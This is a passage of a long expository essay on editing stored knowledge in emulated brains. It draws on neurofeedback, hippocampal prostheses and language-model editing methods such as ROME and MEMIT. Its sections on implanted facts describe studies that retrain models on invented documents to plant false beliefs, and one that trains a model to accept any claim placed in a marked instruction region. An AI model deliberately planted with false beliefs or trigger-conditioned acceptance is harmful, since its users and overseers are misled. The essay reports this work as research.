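The animal experiments all required surgery, but the experiment in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues, 2011) needed only a brain scanner and ten volunteers. The volunteers first took a test on identifying the angle of a striped patch (10, 70 or 130 degrees) in visual noise. They then viewed such patches in the scanner, and the researchers used the scans to build a decoder, a statistical program trained to identify which angle a person was seeing based on activity in the early visual cortex.

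For the next five or ten days the volunteers saw no patches. The researchers randomly chose one angle for each person and asked them to make a green disc grow by somehow controlling activity at the back of the brain. The disc grew when that activity resembled the pattern for the chosen angle, and a larger disc earned the volunteer more money. The volunteers quickly got better at this, but none worked out what the disc measured. Even after the researchers explained it, the volunteers could pick out their own angle no better than chance.

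In the final test, the volunteers had improved at recognising the chosen angle but not the other two. The improvement appeared at only one of four noise levels, where the signal was 6% as strong as the noise, and averaged about 1.8 times the standard deviation between people. Six other people who took only the tests did not improve. The more a volunteer had produced the pattern in total across their sessions, the more they tended to improve, with a correlation of 0.87. With ten people, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.97, and some of it must reflect that six of them trained for twice as long as the others. The result was also controversial, and the team replied to a published comment on it, addressing how such feedback could produce learning at all.

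Shibata and colleagues made volunteers somewhat more sensitive to stripes at one angle, though the volunteers could already see stripes at every angle. This supports a much smaller claim than the researchers' conclusion that their method can "incept" new learning, skills or memory without a person's awareness. They also had to record each person's brain activity while that person looked at real stripes in order to build the decoder. The same method could teach the physician about a new drug only with recordings of her brain made when she already knew about it.

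In 2018 Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues partly got round this by building decoders for feared animals from other people's scans, which they used to reduce volunteers' fear. But the volunteers already knew what snakes and spiders were, and the training changed only how they reacted to them.

### Hippocampal prostheses

A hippocampal memory prosthesis records activity on one side of a damaged region, calculates the signal healthy tissue would have passed on, and delivers it to the other side as electrical pulses. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* (2018) contrasts this stimulation, which is meant to use the brain's own code, with ordinary deep brain stimulation, which delivers a stereotyped pattern of pulses.

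In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013), Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues used such a system to connect pairs of rats. In their task, a rat presses a lever on the left or the right, waits, and must then press the opposite one. Six donor rats had mastered long waits. Five recipients knew the sequence of actions but had never had to remember a lever for more than about three seconds. The paired rats worked at the same time in separate boxes, and the same lever appeared in both. Whenever the donor's hippocampus produced activity that usually led to a correct choice, a computer sent matching pulses to the recipient's hippocampus. The recipient then had to wait 8, 12 or 16 seconds.

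Recipients made significantly more correct choices with the pulses than without them, but still did worse than fully trained rats that had no stimulation. Scrambled pulses didn't help, and neither did the right pulses delivered three seconds late, so the pattern and its timing both mattered. Deadwyler and colleagues called this the transfer of a memory code, but the recipient had just pressed the same lever as the donor, so the pulses gave it no new information. They probably strengthened the recipient's own record of what it had done.

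Earlier work by the same team suggests a more lasting change. After trained rats received pulses based on their own activity in 15 sessions, they also improved on trials without stimulation. Signals passed more strongly between two areas of the hippocampus after sessions with stimulation. This stronger signalling could have made the rats better at remembering levers in general without storing anything about a particular lever.

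Robert Hampson and colleagues reported the first human trial in 2018. Their volunteers were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could locate their seizures. Each patient saw an image, waited, and then had to pick it out from several others. The researchers modelled the activity that preceded the patient's own correct answers and played it back as pulses while the patient looked at a new image. Short-term memory improved by 37% compared with trials without stimulation, and recognition in a later test improved by 35%.

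Such pulses may help by putting the hippocampus into a better state for learning, whatever their pattern. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact and/or Brain Injury* (2022) notes that other groups impaired memory when they stimulated the hippocampus at a fixed high frequency, and suggests that its own method may work because it never exceeds 20 pulses a second. The pattern probably matters too. According to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics* (2026), patterns derived from a patient's own successful trials do significantly better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency.

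Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, came closer to writing particular content. For each of 14 epilepsy patients, they derived fixed patterns of pulses that corresponded to categories of image, such as animals or buildings. They delivered a pattern while the patient looked at an image from that category, and later tested recognition. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one (roughly 15% to 8%). In patients with poor memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the share that changed rose to 37.9%, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

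These patients were looking at the image when the pulses arrived. A pattern for "animal" may have helped someone remember a picture of a horse, but they could not have learned from the pattern that there had been a horse. The method also harmed memory often enough that nobody could yet use it on a physician with confidence. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) calls current memory devices "still largely exploratory", because researchers don't fully understand how human memory works.

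### Whether knowledge could be installed

In the film *The Matrix*, a man learns kung fu in seconds by downloading it through a plug in his head. *Enhance, delete, incept* (2014) compares this with real experiments. In one, researchers played tones to sleeping people while releasing pleasant or unpleasant smells. After waking, the sleepers took a larger sniff when they heard a tone that had accompanied a pleasant smell. They had learned the association without knowing it, but through hearing and smell rather than a direct connection to the brain.

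Experiments that bypass the senses have so far written very little information into brains. The donor's pulses indicated one of two levers, which is one bit per trial. Choosing one angle out of three takes about 1.6 bits. The mice learned a single association, with a good or bad value attached, and the finches learned a duration. None of the experiments wrote in a body of connected facts, such as the contents of a pharmacology course.

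Facts have a structure that associations lack. This is a problem for the optimistic argument that a course is made of many small associations, so what works once could work ten thousand times. Suppose the physician is learning about digoxin, a heart drug. Low potassium makes it more toxic, and many diuretics lower potassium. From these two facts she can work out that the combination is dangerous, even if nobody has warned her about it. Firing her neurons for "diuretic" and "potassium" together might make one idea bring the other to mind, but it would not tell her whether diuretics raise or lower potassium, which she needs to know to infer the danger.

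Pairing could still change what she does. Engineers might attach dread to her outdated belief that hormone therapy protects the heart, much as Ramirez and colleagues attached fear to a box. She would probably prescribe the treatment less often. But she would not know about the trial that discredited it, and she might avoid it even for a patient with severe hot flushes who would benefit. If a colleague asked for her reasons, she would have none to give and might invent some.

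The optimist's case is stronger for small corrections than for new subjects. The physician already has concepts of the heart, the dose and the clot, and a correction might only need to change how some of them connect. A new class of drugs would need new concepts, connected to what she already knows. The experiments on mice and birds show that artificial activity can start ordinary learning, but they don't test whether it can teach an animal a fact that it then uses in reasoning.

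### What an emulation would make easier

Much of the difficulty in these experiments comes from working with living tissue. Each of Deadwyler's rats had 32 electrodes in a hippocampus with hundreds of thousands of neurons, and an optical fibre can light up only a small region. In an emulation, engineers could read and change every synapse. They wouldn't need a virus to label the neurons behind a memory, because they could ask the physician about hormone therapy and record every spike as she answered. They could also control when each individual neuron fires, which might overcome the problem that Ramirez and colleagues suspected in CA1.

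Engineers working on an emulation could also repeat an experiment exactly. Ramirez's team needed separate control animals because nobody can put the same mouse through the same day twice, once with the light and once without. The engineers could start two branches from one snapshot, edit one of them, and give both the same conversation. If they also used the same random numbers in both branches to simulate the brain's noise, any difference in the answers would come from the edit.

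Reversal is harder in tissue, but possible. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues taught rats to fear the stimulation of fibres leading into the amygdala. Slow pulses of light then weakened those connections and the fear disappeared, while fast pulses strengthened them again and the fear returned. This is one of the few experiments to change the strength of a memory's connections after learning, though it could only push them up or down. Engineers could restore an emulation's connections to their exact earlier values. The simplest way would be to restart the physician from a snapshot taken before the edit, but she would lose everything that had happened to her since. Restoring only the edited synapses would keep her later memories, but some of those might depend on the edit.

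Even with full access, engineers would not know what any synapse means. A recording made while the physician answered would include activity for the sound of the question, her memory of a particular patient and her irritation at being tested. Engineers could ask the question in many ways and look for activity common to all her answers, as a decoder does, but that would show only which activity accompanies the belief. To find out which connections produce the belief, they would have to change some connections and observe the effect.

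Testing synapses one at a time is impractical. Even at a thousand synapses per neuron, a human brain has 86 trillion. At one second per test, the search would take nearly three million years, or almost three thousand on a machine running at a thousand times natural speed. Many copies could share the work, although each might be a conscious person. Even then the search would probably fail, because a belief is likely to depend on many synapses together, and changing any single one may have no visible effect.

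The connections that support one memory also support others. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (2014) reports that exploring a single box can label 40% to 70% of the neurons in CA1. If medical knowledge overlaps in a similar way, engineers could identify every synapse behind the physician's belief about hormone therapy and still be unable to change them without disturbing something else she knows.

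## Calculating a change to stored knowledge

The engineers who correct the physician's belief about hormone therapy want her to hold the current view and the rest of her mind to stay as it was. They can rarely achieve both aims perfectly, because the belief shares synapses with other memories, so they need a way to weigh one aim against the other.

They can state this as an optimisation problem. Let θ stand for all the emulation's parameters and δ for the change to them. The engineers look for the δ that gives the smallest value of

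L(θ + δ) + λ D(θ, θ + δ)

The first term, called the loss, measures how far the physician's answers about hormone therapy are from the target. It falls to zero when she always gives the current view. The second term is a penalty for any other change, and the number λ sets how much the penalty counts. If λ is tiny, she learns the new view almost regardless of how much the rest of her mind changes, and if it is huge, the best solution is to change nothing.

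The main difficulty is choosing the penalty D. The simplest option sums the squared changes to the parameters, but a small change to one synapse may matter far more than a large change to another. The engineers could instead penalise changes in her responses to other questions. That is closer to what they care about, but they would have to choose the questions, and the penalty would not protect a memory that none of the questions tested.

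A direct edit changes only a few chosen connections, and a single formula can sometimes give the change, δ. Retraining can change every connection in the network, so δ has to be found through a step-by-step search.

### Retraining a simulated brain

Retraining usually relies on gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, and each number is the rate at which the total error would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The algorithm moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the total error, calculates a new gradient and repeats.

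One way to find the gradient is to slightly change a single parameter, run the whole simulation again and note the difference, but this takes a separate run for every parameter. Backpropagation, the method used to train modern AI, runs the simulation once and then works backwards through it, and the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of parameters. It needs software that can calculate a derivative for every step of the simulation, which the standard programs for simulating neurons could not do.

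Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) introduced *Jaxley*, a simulator that can calculate gradients. They used it to build a network of 2,000 detailed neurons and a million synapses, with 3.2 million adjustable parameters. Simulating 200 milliseconds of activity took 21 seconds on one graphics processor, and calculating the gradient took 144 seconds. Estimating the gradient by changing one parameter at a time would have taken more than two years.

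They also trained a network with about 100,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, and it classified 94.2% of new images correctly. The algorithm adjusted synapses and ion channels, the pores that carry current into and out of a neuron, without using the network's own plasticity. The overall range of synaptic strengths looked much the same after training. But when the researchers reset some groups of parameters to their starting values, accuracy dropped, sometimes to the level of guessing. An engineer who compared only summary statistics of the physician's synapses before and after retraining could therefore miss a large change in what she knew.

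The physician has at least 27 million times as many synapses as the larger network had parameters. Deistler and colleagues fitted up to one second of activity, and longer stretches are hard because the calculation has to go back through every time step. With their time step of 0.025 milliseconds, thirty seconds of thought about an examination question would take 1.2 million steps. The descent can also get stuck where every small change makes the result worse, although a better solution exists elsewhere. Each round of retraining requires running the emulation, so a conscious physician might have to answer the same question thousands of times.

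Recordings of a brain's activity are often compatible with many different sets of parameters, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, so a faster simulator would not settle which solution to choose. The Jaxley team found this in a model of a single neuron with 1,390 parameters, where simulated voltage recordings from every branch determined the density of some ion channels quite tightly but barely constrained others. A licensing examination would constrain a brain far less. An enormous number of parameter settings could produce a brain that passes it, most of them with little trace of the physician's memories, and only the penalty D keeps the search close to her.

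### An edit in a very small memory

The mathematics of a direct edit is easiest to follow in a linear associative memory, a model that James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen each described in 1972. A pattern of activity in one group of neurons, the key, produces a pattern in a second group, the value. The key might represent "hormone therapy after menopause" and the value "protects the heart". Multiplying the key k by a matrix W of connection strengths gives the value Wk, and the same matrix can store many pairs.

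To make k produce a new value v, engineers can use the formula

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the error in the current output, kᵀ is the key written as a row, and kᵀk is its squared length. Each connection changes in proportion to its input neuron's activity times the error at its output neuron. Of all the changes that produce v exactly, this one has the smallest sum of squares.

Suppose each group has two neurons and W is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every key produces itself. The engineers want the key (1, 0) to produce (0, 1). The error is (−1, 1), and the formula changes the rows of W to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now produces (0, 1).

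But the edit also changed the output for a second stored key, (0.6, 0.8), which used to return (0.6, 0.8) and now returns (0, 1.4). A third key, (0, 1), still returns (0, 1) because it is at right angles to the edited key. In general, the output for any other key q changes by the error multiplied by kᵀq / kᵀk, which measures how much q overlaps with the edited key k. The overlap is 0.6 for the second key and zero for the third.

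Memories interfere, then, to the extent that their patterns of activity share the same neurons. In mice, the memories of two boxes overlapped much less in the dentate gyrus than in CA1, so the dentate gyrus would probably be the safer place to edit one of them. A brain can keep memories apart in this way only up to a limit, because a group of n neurons can hold at most n keys at right angles to one another, and any further key must overlap with some of them.

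### Protecting what is already stored

Engineers who know which keys are in use can reduce the damage. They put the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, calculate C = KKᵀ, which summarises how often and how strongly the input neurons are active together, and use

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

If the first two keys in the example are the stored ones, C⁻¹k is (1, −0.75), and the rows of the new matrix are (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The edit still works, and the second memory is now unchanged. The key (0, 1), which the plain edit left alone, moves to (0.75, 0.25). This is harmless if nothing uses that key. If it belongs to a third memory, the engineers can include it in C, but two neurons cannot keep three independent memories apart, so the edit will still change at least one of the other two.

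| Key | Output before | Plain edit | C from first two keys | C from all three keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.23, 1.17) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.29, 0.71) |

In the last column, the squared changes to the second and third memories add up to 0.44, compared with 0.72 for the plain edit. The total damage is smaller, but it now affects both memories.

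To calculate C for the physician, the engineers would have to record her brain at work. A week of recordings on the ward would protect the knowledge she used there. But she might not think of the house she grew up in that week, and the formula would then treat the neurons behind that memory as free for other uses.

### Facts in language models

Researchers have tried these formulas on language models, AI systems that learn to predict text. Some layers in these models work rather like associative memories, so these experiments are the nearest measured case of editing knowledge in a large network.

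Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the weighted formula in their ROME method. To find where a model stored the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they scrambled its internal signal for "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. They then restored the original signals one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, a cluster of important signals appeared in the middle layers, at the last part of the subject's name. They took the signal there as the key, searched by gradient descent for a value that would make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle", and wrote the pair into one layer. They computed the matrix C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

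On a standard set of questions, models edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, but the edits worked in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might not mention it when asked about landmarks there, because the key was the tower, not the city. An edit to the physician could fail in the same way. She might give the current view when asked about hormone therapy, yet still think of hormones when a patient with heart disease asks what to take.

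A second method, MEMIT, adds many facts in one batch. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, treated errors on the new facts and changes to the old ones as two sums of squares to be made small together, much like the L and D of the general problem. The solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, R holds the errors on them, and C₀ is the summary of old keys multiplied by a weight. They added 10,000 facts to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. It then answered 96.7% of the questions correctly, and 89.7% when they rephrased them. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they added the same facts one after another with ROME, the model answered only 21.0% correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

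### Whether implanted facts spread and hold

A doctor needs to be able to apply a new fact to a patient she hasn't encountered before, as well as recite it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models treat an implanted fact as they treat their other knowledge. The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, usually one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing the program for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

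AlphaEdit, a direct-editing method descended from MEMIT, often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. Stating the fact in the model's instructions worked on the indirect tasks, but the model often stopped affirming it when challenged. The most successful method was retraining on a mix of invented documents and ordinary web pages, about 40,000 of each. The invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, were written as if the fact were true. The retrained models used the fact in tasks quite unlike the documents. They mostly continued to affirm it through four rounds of debate, and even when told that their training had just included something false.

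The method worked less well for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained a detector on a smaller model's internal signals. It distinguished most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. They caution that a model may represent an implanted fact differently from a true one without disbelieving it.

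The result may be encouraging for the physician, since her corrections would be true and would fit much of what she already knows. But they would also have to displace beliefs she has used for decades. Her engineers could expect varied retraining to work better than editing a few synapses, though it would change more of her brain.

Work on other models mostly agrees. *SAKE* (2025) edited what audio models know about sounds. When the edits were made one after another, most methods scored below the 27.5% expected from random guessing at carrying a change over to connected knowledge. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught models new facts through stories and questions that required several steps of reasoning. The stories helped with every training method and data set in the comparison. Medical schools teach with case histories for similar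 reasons, although a person reading a case also draws on their own experience.

A less obvious problem with retraining on documents is that it can weaken a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether things were real or fictional. The list mixed real things with famous inventions such as Hogwarts and things whose names the researchers had made up, such as the mineral "orrenite". Models retrained on documents about a single false fact lost much of this ability, though their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. An emulated physician with this kind of damage could pass her licensing exam and still believe that a made-up drug was real.

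Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model to accept any claim they placed in a marked part of its instructions. After training on 10,000 claims, it treated new ones as its own knowledge 86% of the time, up from 9% before training. The model kept most of its sense of what was real, but it gave up the claims more easily under pressure than models retrained on a single fact.

### Thousands of corrections in succession

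Medicine changes every month, so the hospital would update the physician repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported that models edited repeatedly with ROME or MEMIT, two early methods, first lost other facts slowly and then collapsed. Newer methods allow many more edits before a model collapses.

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to a model in 20 rounds of 100. The model still worked well for about ten rounds, then deteriorated quickly, and by the twentieth it had lost almost all its general ability. They traced the failure to the structure of the edited matrices. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, some of which affect the output much more strongly than others. When they kept only the strongest directions,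 which made up 5% of the total strength, the model retained about 63% of its performance on language tests. Disturbing strong directions also did far more harm than disturbing weak ones by the same amount. The edits had slowly turned the strong directions until they were almost at right angles to their original positions. The researchers then removed the part of each edit that affected these directions, which kept models usable through as many as 20,000 edits.

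Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, addressed how errors build up from one edit to the next. They proved that the size of the parameters can grow in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, but grows at most logarithmically if each edit protects them. Their method calculates each new edit so that the result is the same as making all the edits so far in a single batch, which keeps the growth below a fixed limit. Engineers need to keep the original parameters and a running total of statistics about the keys, but not every old key.

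With this method, a model with eight billion parameters gave the new answer for 98.8% of facts after 1,000 edits and for 91.3% after 10,000. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. Success on rephrased questions was lower, falling from 54.4% to 49.0%. A measure of whether unrelated answers stayed the same was low throughout, at 11.3% and then 8.8%. Such scores can be low even before editing (GPT-J scored 27.0% on a comparable test), but the decline suggests that some damage accumulated.

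Protection against interference also depends on how well the engineers know what is stored. AlphaEdit confines each edit to directions that the existing keys don't use. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that engineers have to estimate those directions from a limited sample, so each edit slightly alters old knowledge, and the changes add up. The oldest corrections tend to be damaged most. *HiEdit* (2026) compared methods after 2,000 to 20,000 edits and found that the competing methods often produced garbled output or lost edits, especially the earlier ones.

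For the physician, these results favour calculating all her corrections together from one snapshot over patching her every month. But unlike a language model, she keeps changing between edits. After a year of practice she has new memories that the old snapshot lacks, and engineers who recalculated from it would have to transfer those too.

### Copying from another brain

Each brain encodes knowledge differently, which is an obstacle to the simpler approach of copying the relevant synapses from a young doctor who already knows current medicine. Similar genes build both brains, but chance and experience shape the fine wiring, and in most of the cortex no neuron in one brain has an exact counterpart in the other. The glomeruli that let researchers implant an odour memory in mice are an unusually orderly exception.

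The two-neuron memory shows how a change copied accurately from one brain can alter the wrong memory in another. Suppose the young doctor's brain stores the same things as the physician's, but with the two neurons in each group swapped. The change that corrects the young doctor's belief about hormone therapy has the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the engineers add it to the physician's matrix, her key for hormone therapy, (1, 0), still produces (1, 0), so she keeps her old belief. Her key (0, 1), which stands for something else, now produces (1, 0) as well.

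If the engineers knew about the swap, they could translate the change before adding it. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* points out that artificial networks that share no parameters can be almost the same after the right reordering. Real brains differ in how many neurons they have and in what they have learned, so no simple reordering would match them.

Neuroscientists have had some success in matching brains by their activity. In 2011 James Haxby and colleagues scanned people who were watching the same action film and calculated how to rotate each person's responses into a shared space of 35 dimensions. A decoder built from other people's scans could then identify what someone was seeing about as well as one built from that person's own scans. This technique, called hyperalignment, produced the decoders in the fear-reduction experiment. In 2023 Mostafa Safaie and colleagues aligned recordings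 of neurons from different monkeys, and a decoder trained to read movements from one animal's motor cortex then worked on another's.

These methods translate patterns of activity, and nobody has used them to translate synapses, but they could still help with an edit. Engineers might record the young doctor's activity while she thinks about the heart risks of hormone therapy, translate the pattern into the physician's code and use it as the new value v. This should work best for ideas that both women have, because the translation comes from experiences they share. It gives little guidance on where to put the concept of a drug that only one of them has heard of. Retraining avoids this problem because the engineers can use the young doctor's answers as the target without knowing how her brain produces them.

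Researchers can avoid this problem with language models in one special case. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes grafting, which means training one version of a model on new information and adding the resulting parameter change to another version. This is possible because both versions developed from the same parameters and still represent information in largely the same way, whereas the physician and the young doctor have no such common starting point.

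### What may carry over to a brain

The arithmetic of overlap should hold for any network that stores several associations in the same connections, not only for the design most language models use. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to a network built quite differently. Brains have the same basic problem, which sleep replay may help to solve. The advantage of varied examples over a single edited fact may carry over too, but the evidence comes only from text, and none of the language-model experiments tested a skill like finding a vein by feel.

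The formulas themselves are less likely to transfer. They assume a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix and passes the result forward. The brain's circuits are full of loops, so an edited synapse affects the signals that later come back to it. A biological neuron also generally either excites or inhibits the neurons it contacts, while the formulas may require a connection to switch from one to the other. Engineers could forbid such switches, but the edit would then be less exact. The emulation's plasticity would also keep changing connection strengths after the edit, so the processes that hold a neuron's activity steady might weaken a connection the engineers had just strengthened.

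A person also stores a belief in more than one way. A language model usually has no memory of learning a fact, whereas the physician remembers the lectures in which she heard that hormones protect the heart and the patients she treated accordingly. If the engineers change only the belief, those memories will contradict the new one. Replay of the old cases during sleep might gradually restore the old belief. She might also notice the conflict, look up the evidence and end up with better reasons for the new view than the edit gave her. The retrained models in Slocum and colleagues' study seldom did anything like this, and up to about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text) of extra reasoning made almost no difference to their conclusions.

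### Testing an edit before use

The engineers could test the edit on a branch before anyone decided whether to edit the physician. But the branch might be a conscious person, so even the test would need a justification.

No standard set of tests exists for emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues call for testing an emulation's behaviour in a body and its responses to deliberate disturbances, as well as how well it predicts activity. Linssen and Koene propose a battery to compare an emulation with the person it came from. Testers would first check how often neurons fire, how regular the intervals between spikes are and how closely groups of neurons synchronise. They would then give standard psychological tests, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, or working out the new rule for sorting cards after it changes without warning. The battery can also include questions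 about private memories and aptitude tests in the person's own profession.

Engineers could run the same battery before and after an edit. These tests measure correspondence, so a higher score is not automatically better. Linssen and Koene would expect the emulation of someone with dyslexia to have dyslexia too. If an edit about hormones left the physician with a much better memory for faces, the engineers should treat that as a side effect and look for its cause.

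The edited and unedited branches will inevitably differ somewhat. Brain activity may be chaotic, and even a harmless edit could soon lead the two to choose different words. The engineers would therefore need to know how much two unedited branches differ when only the random noise varies. A change in the edited branch would count as a side effect only if it clearly exceeded that difference.

Results from language models suggest several additions to the battery. Testers should ask about the corrected belief in several wordings and from both directions, and give the physician cases where it matters but nobody mentions it. A sceptical colleague should argue with her. Testers should also check neighbouring knowledge, such as whether she still offers hormone therapy for severe hot flushes, and ask her which of several drugs are real. Narrow training has sometimes changed a language model's general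 conduct, so they should watch how she treats people when medicine is not the subject. Some tests should wait until she has slept and worked for several weeks, because plasticity could undo an edit or spread its effects.

The testers would have to withhold some questions from the engineers. Once an algorithm has adjusted the physician's parameters until she passes a particular test, her result on that test is weak evidence about the rest of her mind. Sutradhar and Roger faced this problem when they trained a model directly against one of their own measures of belief, and they warned that the measure had become harder to trust.

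Testing only a sample of memories can also miss damage. If testers check 1,000 of the physician's memories at random and find none damaged, they can be about 95% confident that the edit damaged no more than 0.3% of all her memories. If she has a million, as many as 3,000 could still be damaged. A random sample is hard to draw, too, because nobody has a list of what she remembers. Linssen and Koene regard a comprehensive battery of tests as necessary but not sufficient to establish that an emulation is faithful, and the same applies to an edited emulation.

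## Adding modules, training copies and merging what they learned

Any change to the physician's synapses might damage a memory that nobody thought to test. Her engineers could avoid much of that risk by leaving her synapses alone and adding the new medical knowledge as a separate module. They could also train several copies of her and keep the one that learned best, or try to combine what the copies had learned.

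### A searchable store

The simplest module is a medical database that she can search. Engineers already attach such stores to language models, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, used it to make a model answer questions about Clark's philosophical work. They divided 58 of his publications into 7,931 paragraphs, and a second program turned each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that paragraphs with similar meanings got similar lists. When a user asked a question, the software converted it in the same way, found the 20 paragraphs with the closest lists and gave them to the model along with the question, without changing any of the model's parameters.

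The model used Clark's term "wideware" as he does when it had the store. Without it, the model didn't recognise the term under its default instructions but got it right when the researchers told it to impersonate Clark, so its training data probably included Clark's work. The search also sometimes missed details. When the researchers divided the same publications into 1,086 longer sections, the model could no longer answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, because a single list of numbers now represented several pages and a passing mention of a cat hardly affected it.

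The physician could read her search results on a screen in a virtual office. A faster link would decode her question from her brain activity and return the answer as words she seemed to hear. This is more plausible than decoding her concept of a drug, because implanted devices already turn paralysed people's attempted speech into text.

A store could include a new guideline on the day it was published, and engineers could disconnect the store at any time. But the physician would have to know when to search it. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) gives the example of an economist who needs a physicist's knowledge. The two fields may be connected in a way that only someone who knew both would notice, and the economist can't ask about the connection without first suspecting that it exists. Similarly, the physician could look up digoxin and a diuretic separately without thinking to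 check the combination.

Her false beliefs are a bigger problem, because the store would not remove them. Smart and colleagues describe a newer version of the technique in which the model searches only when it predicts that its own memory will give a poor answer. If the physician searched only when she was unsure, she would never check whether hormone therapy protects the heart, because she is sure that it does. The module could monitor her decisions and interrupt her, but doctors already override most drug-safety alerts from hospital software.

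### A network joined to the brain

Sotala and Valpola propose a closer connection through an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex the way parts of the cortex do with each other. They base the idea on a theory of attention called biased competition. Each area of cortex can usually interpret its input in several ways, and signals from neighbouring areas favour the interpretation that fits their own activity. As a result, many areas tend to represent the same object at once. An exocortex that followed the same rules and had enough connections could influence what the physician was thinking about and be influenced by it.

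Connecting an exocortex to a living brain would be difficult. Sotala and Valpola estimate that it would need at least millions of connections; the two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million fibres. In an emulation, adding a connection means editing a data file.

The physician would still have to learn what the new signals meant. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years, as recovery from a brain injury does. At 1,000 times natural speed, a year would pass in under nine hours of clock time, but she would experience the whole year. Her own synapses would also change as she learned, so this kind of module would alter her original parameters.

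The proposal assumes that most of the cortex runs variations of one algorithm. If so, engineers would not have to design a different extension for each area. When surgeons rerouted nerves in young animals, the area that normally handles sound developed responses to vision instead. This is good evidence that the cortex can adapt to unfamiliar input early in life, but weaker evidence that a seventy-year-old woman's cortex could do the same. However, Sotala and Valpola also point to adults who learned to see, in a limited way, through a display on the tongue.

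### When a store counts as part of the mind

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers 1998) argues that there isn't always a real difference between using a database, as the physician would, and knowing something she had learned. The paper imagines Inga, who remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When they want to see an exhibition there, Inga consults her memory, Otto consults his notebook, and both walk to 53rd Street. We say that Inga believed the museum was there even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argued that we should say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

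They listed four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting the notebook, he can get at the information easily, and he accepts it automatically when he finds it. The information is also there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They were less sure that belief requires this last feature, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

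A database that the physician used constantly and trusted would have the first three features. It would lack the fourth, because the hospital would have filled it with entries she had never considered. A direct edit, in which engineers write new synaptic strengths into her brain, would lack it too. If lacking the fourth feature means that the database doesn't give her beliefs, then the edit doesn't either, at least until she has thought about the result.

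The main objection is that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, call the mistake of thinking it does the coupling-constitution fallacy. The nerves that make a muscle contract, for example, are closely connected to the muscle but aren't part of it. Adams and Aizawa think that whether a process is mental depends on what kind of process it is. They hold that mental processes involve representations whose meaning, unlike that of written words, doesn't depend on social convention, and that they follow psychological laws that notebooks don't. People tend to remember the first and last items on a list best, for example, while a notebook preserves every item equally well. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, notes that Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could in principle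 extend beyond the brain, but deny that any actually does.

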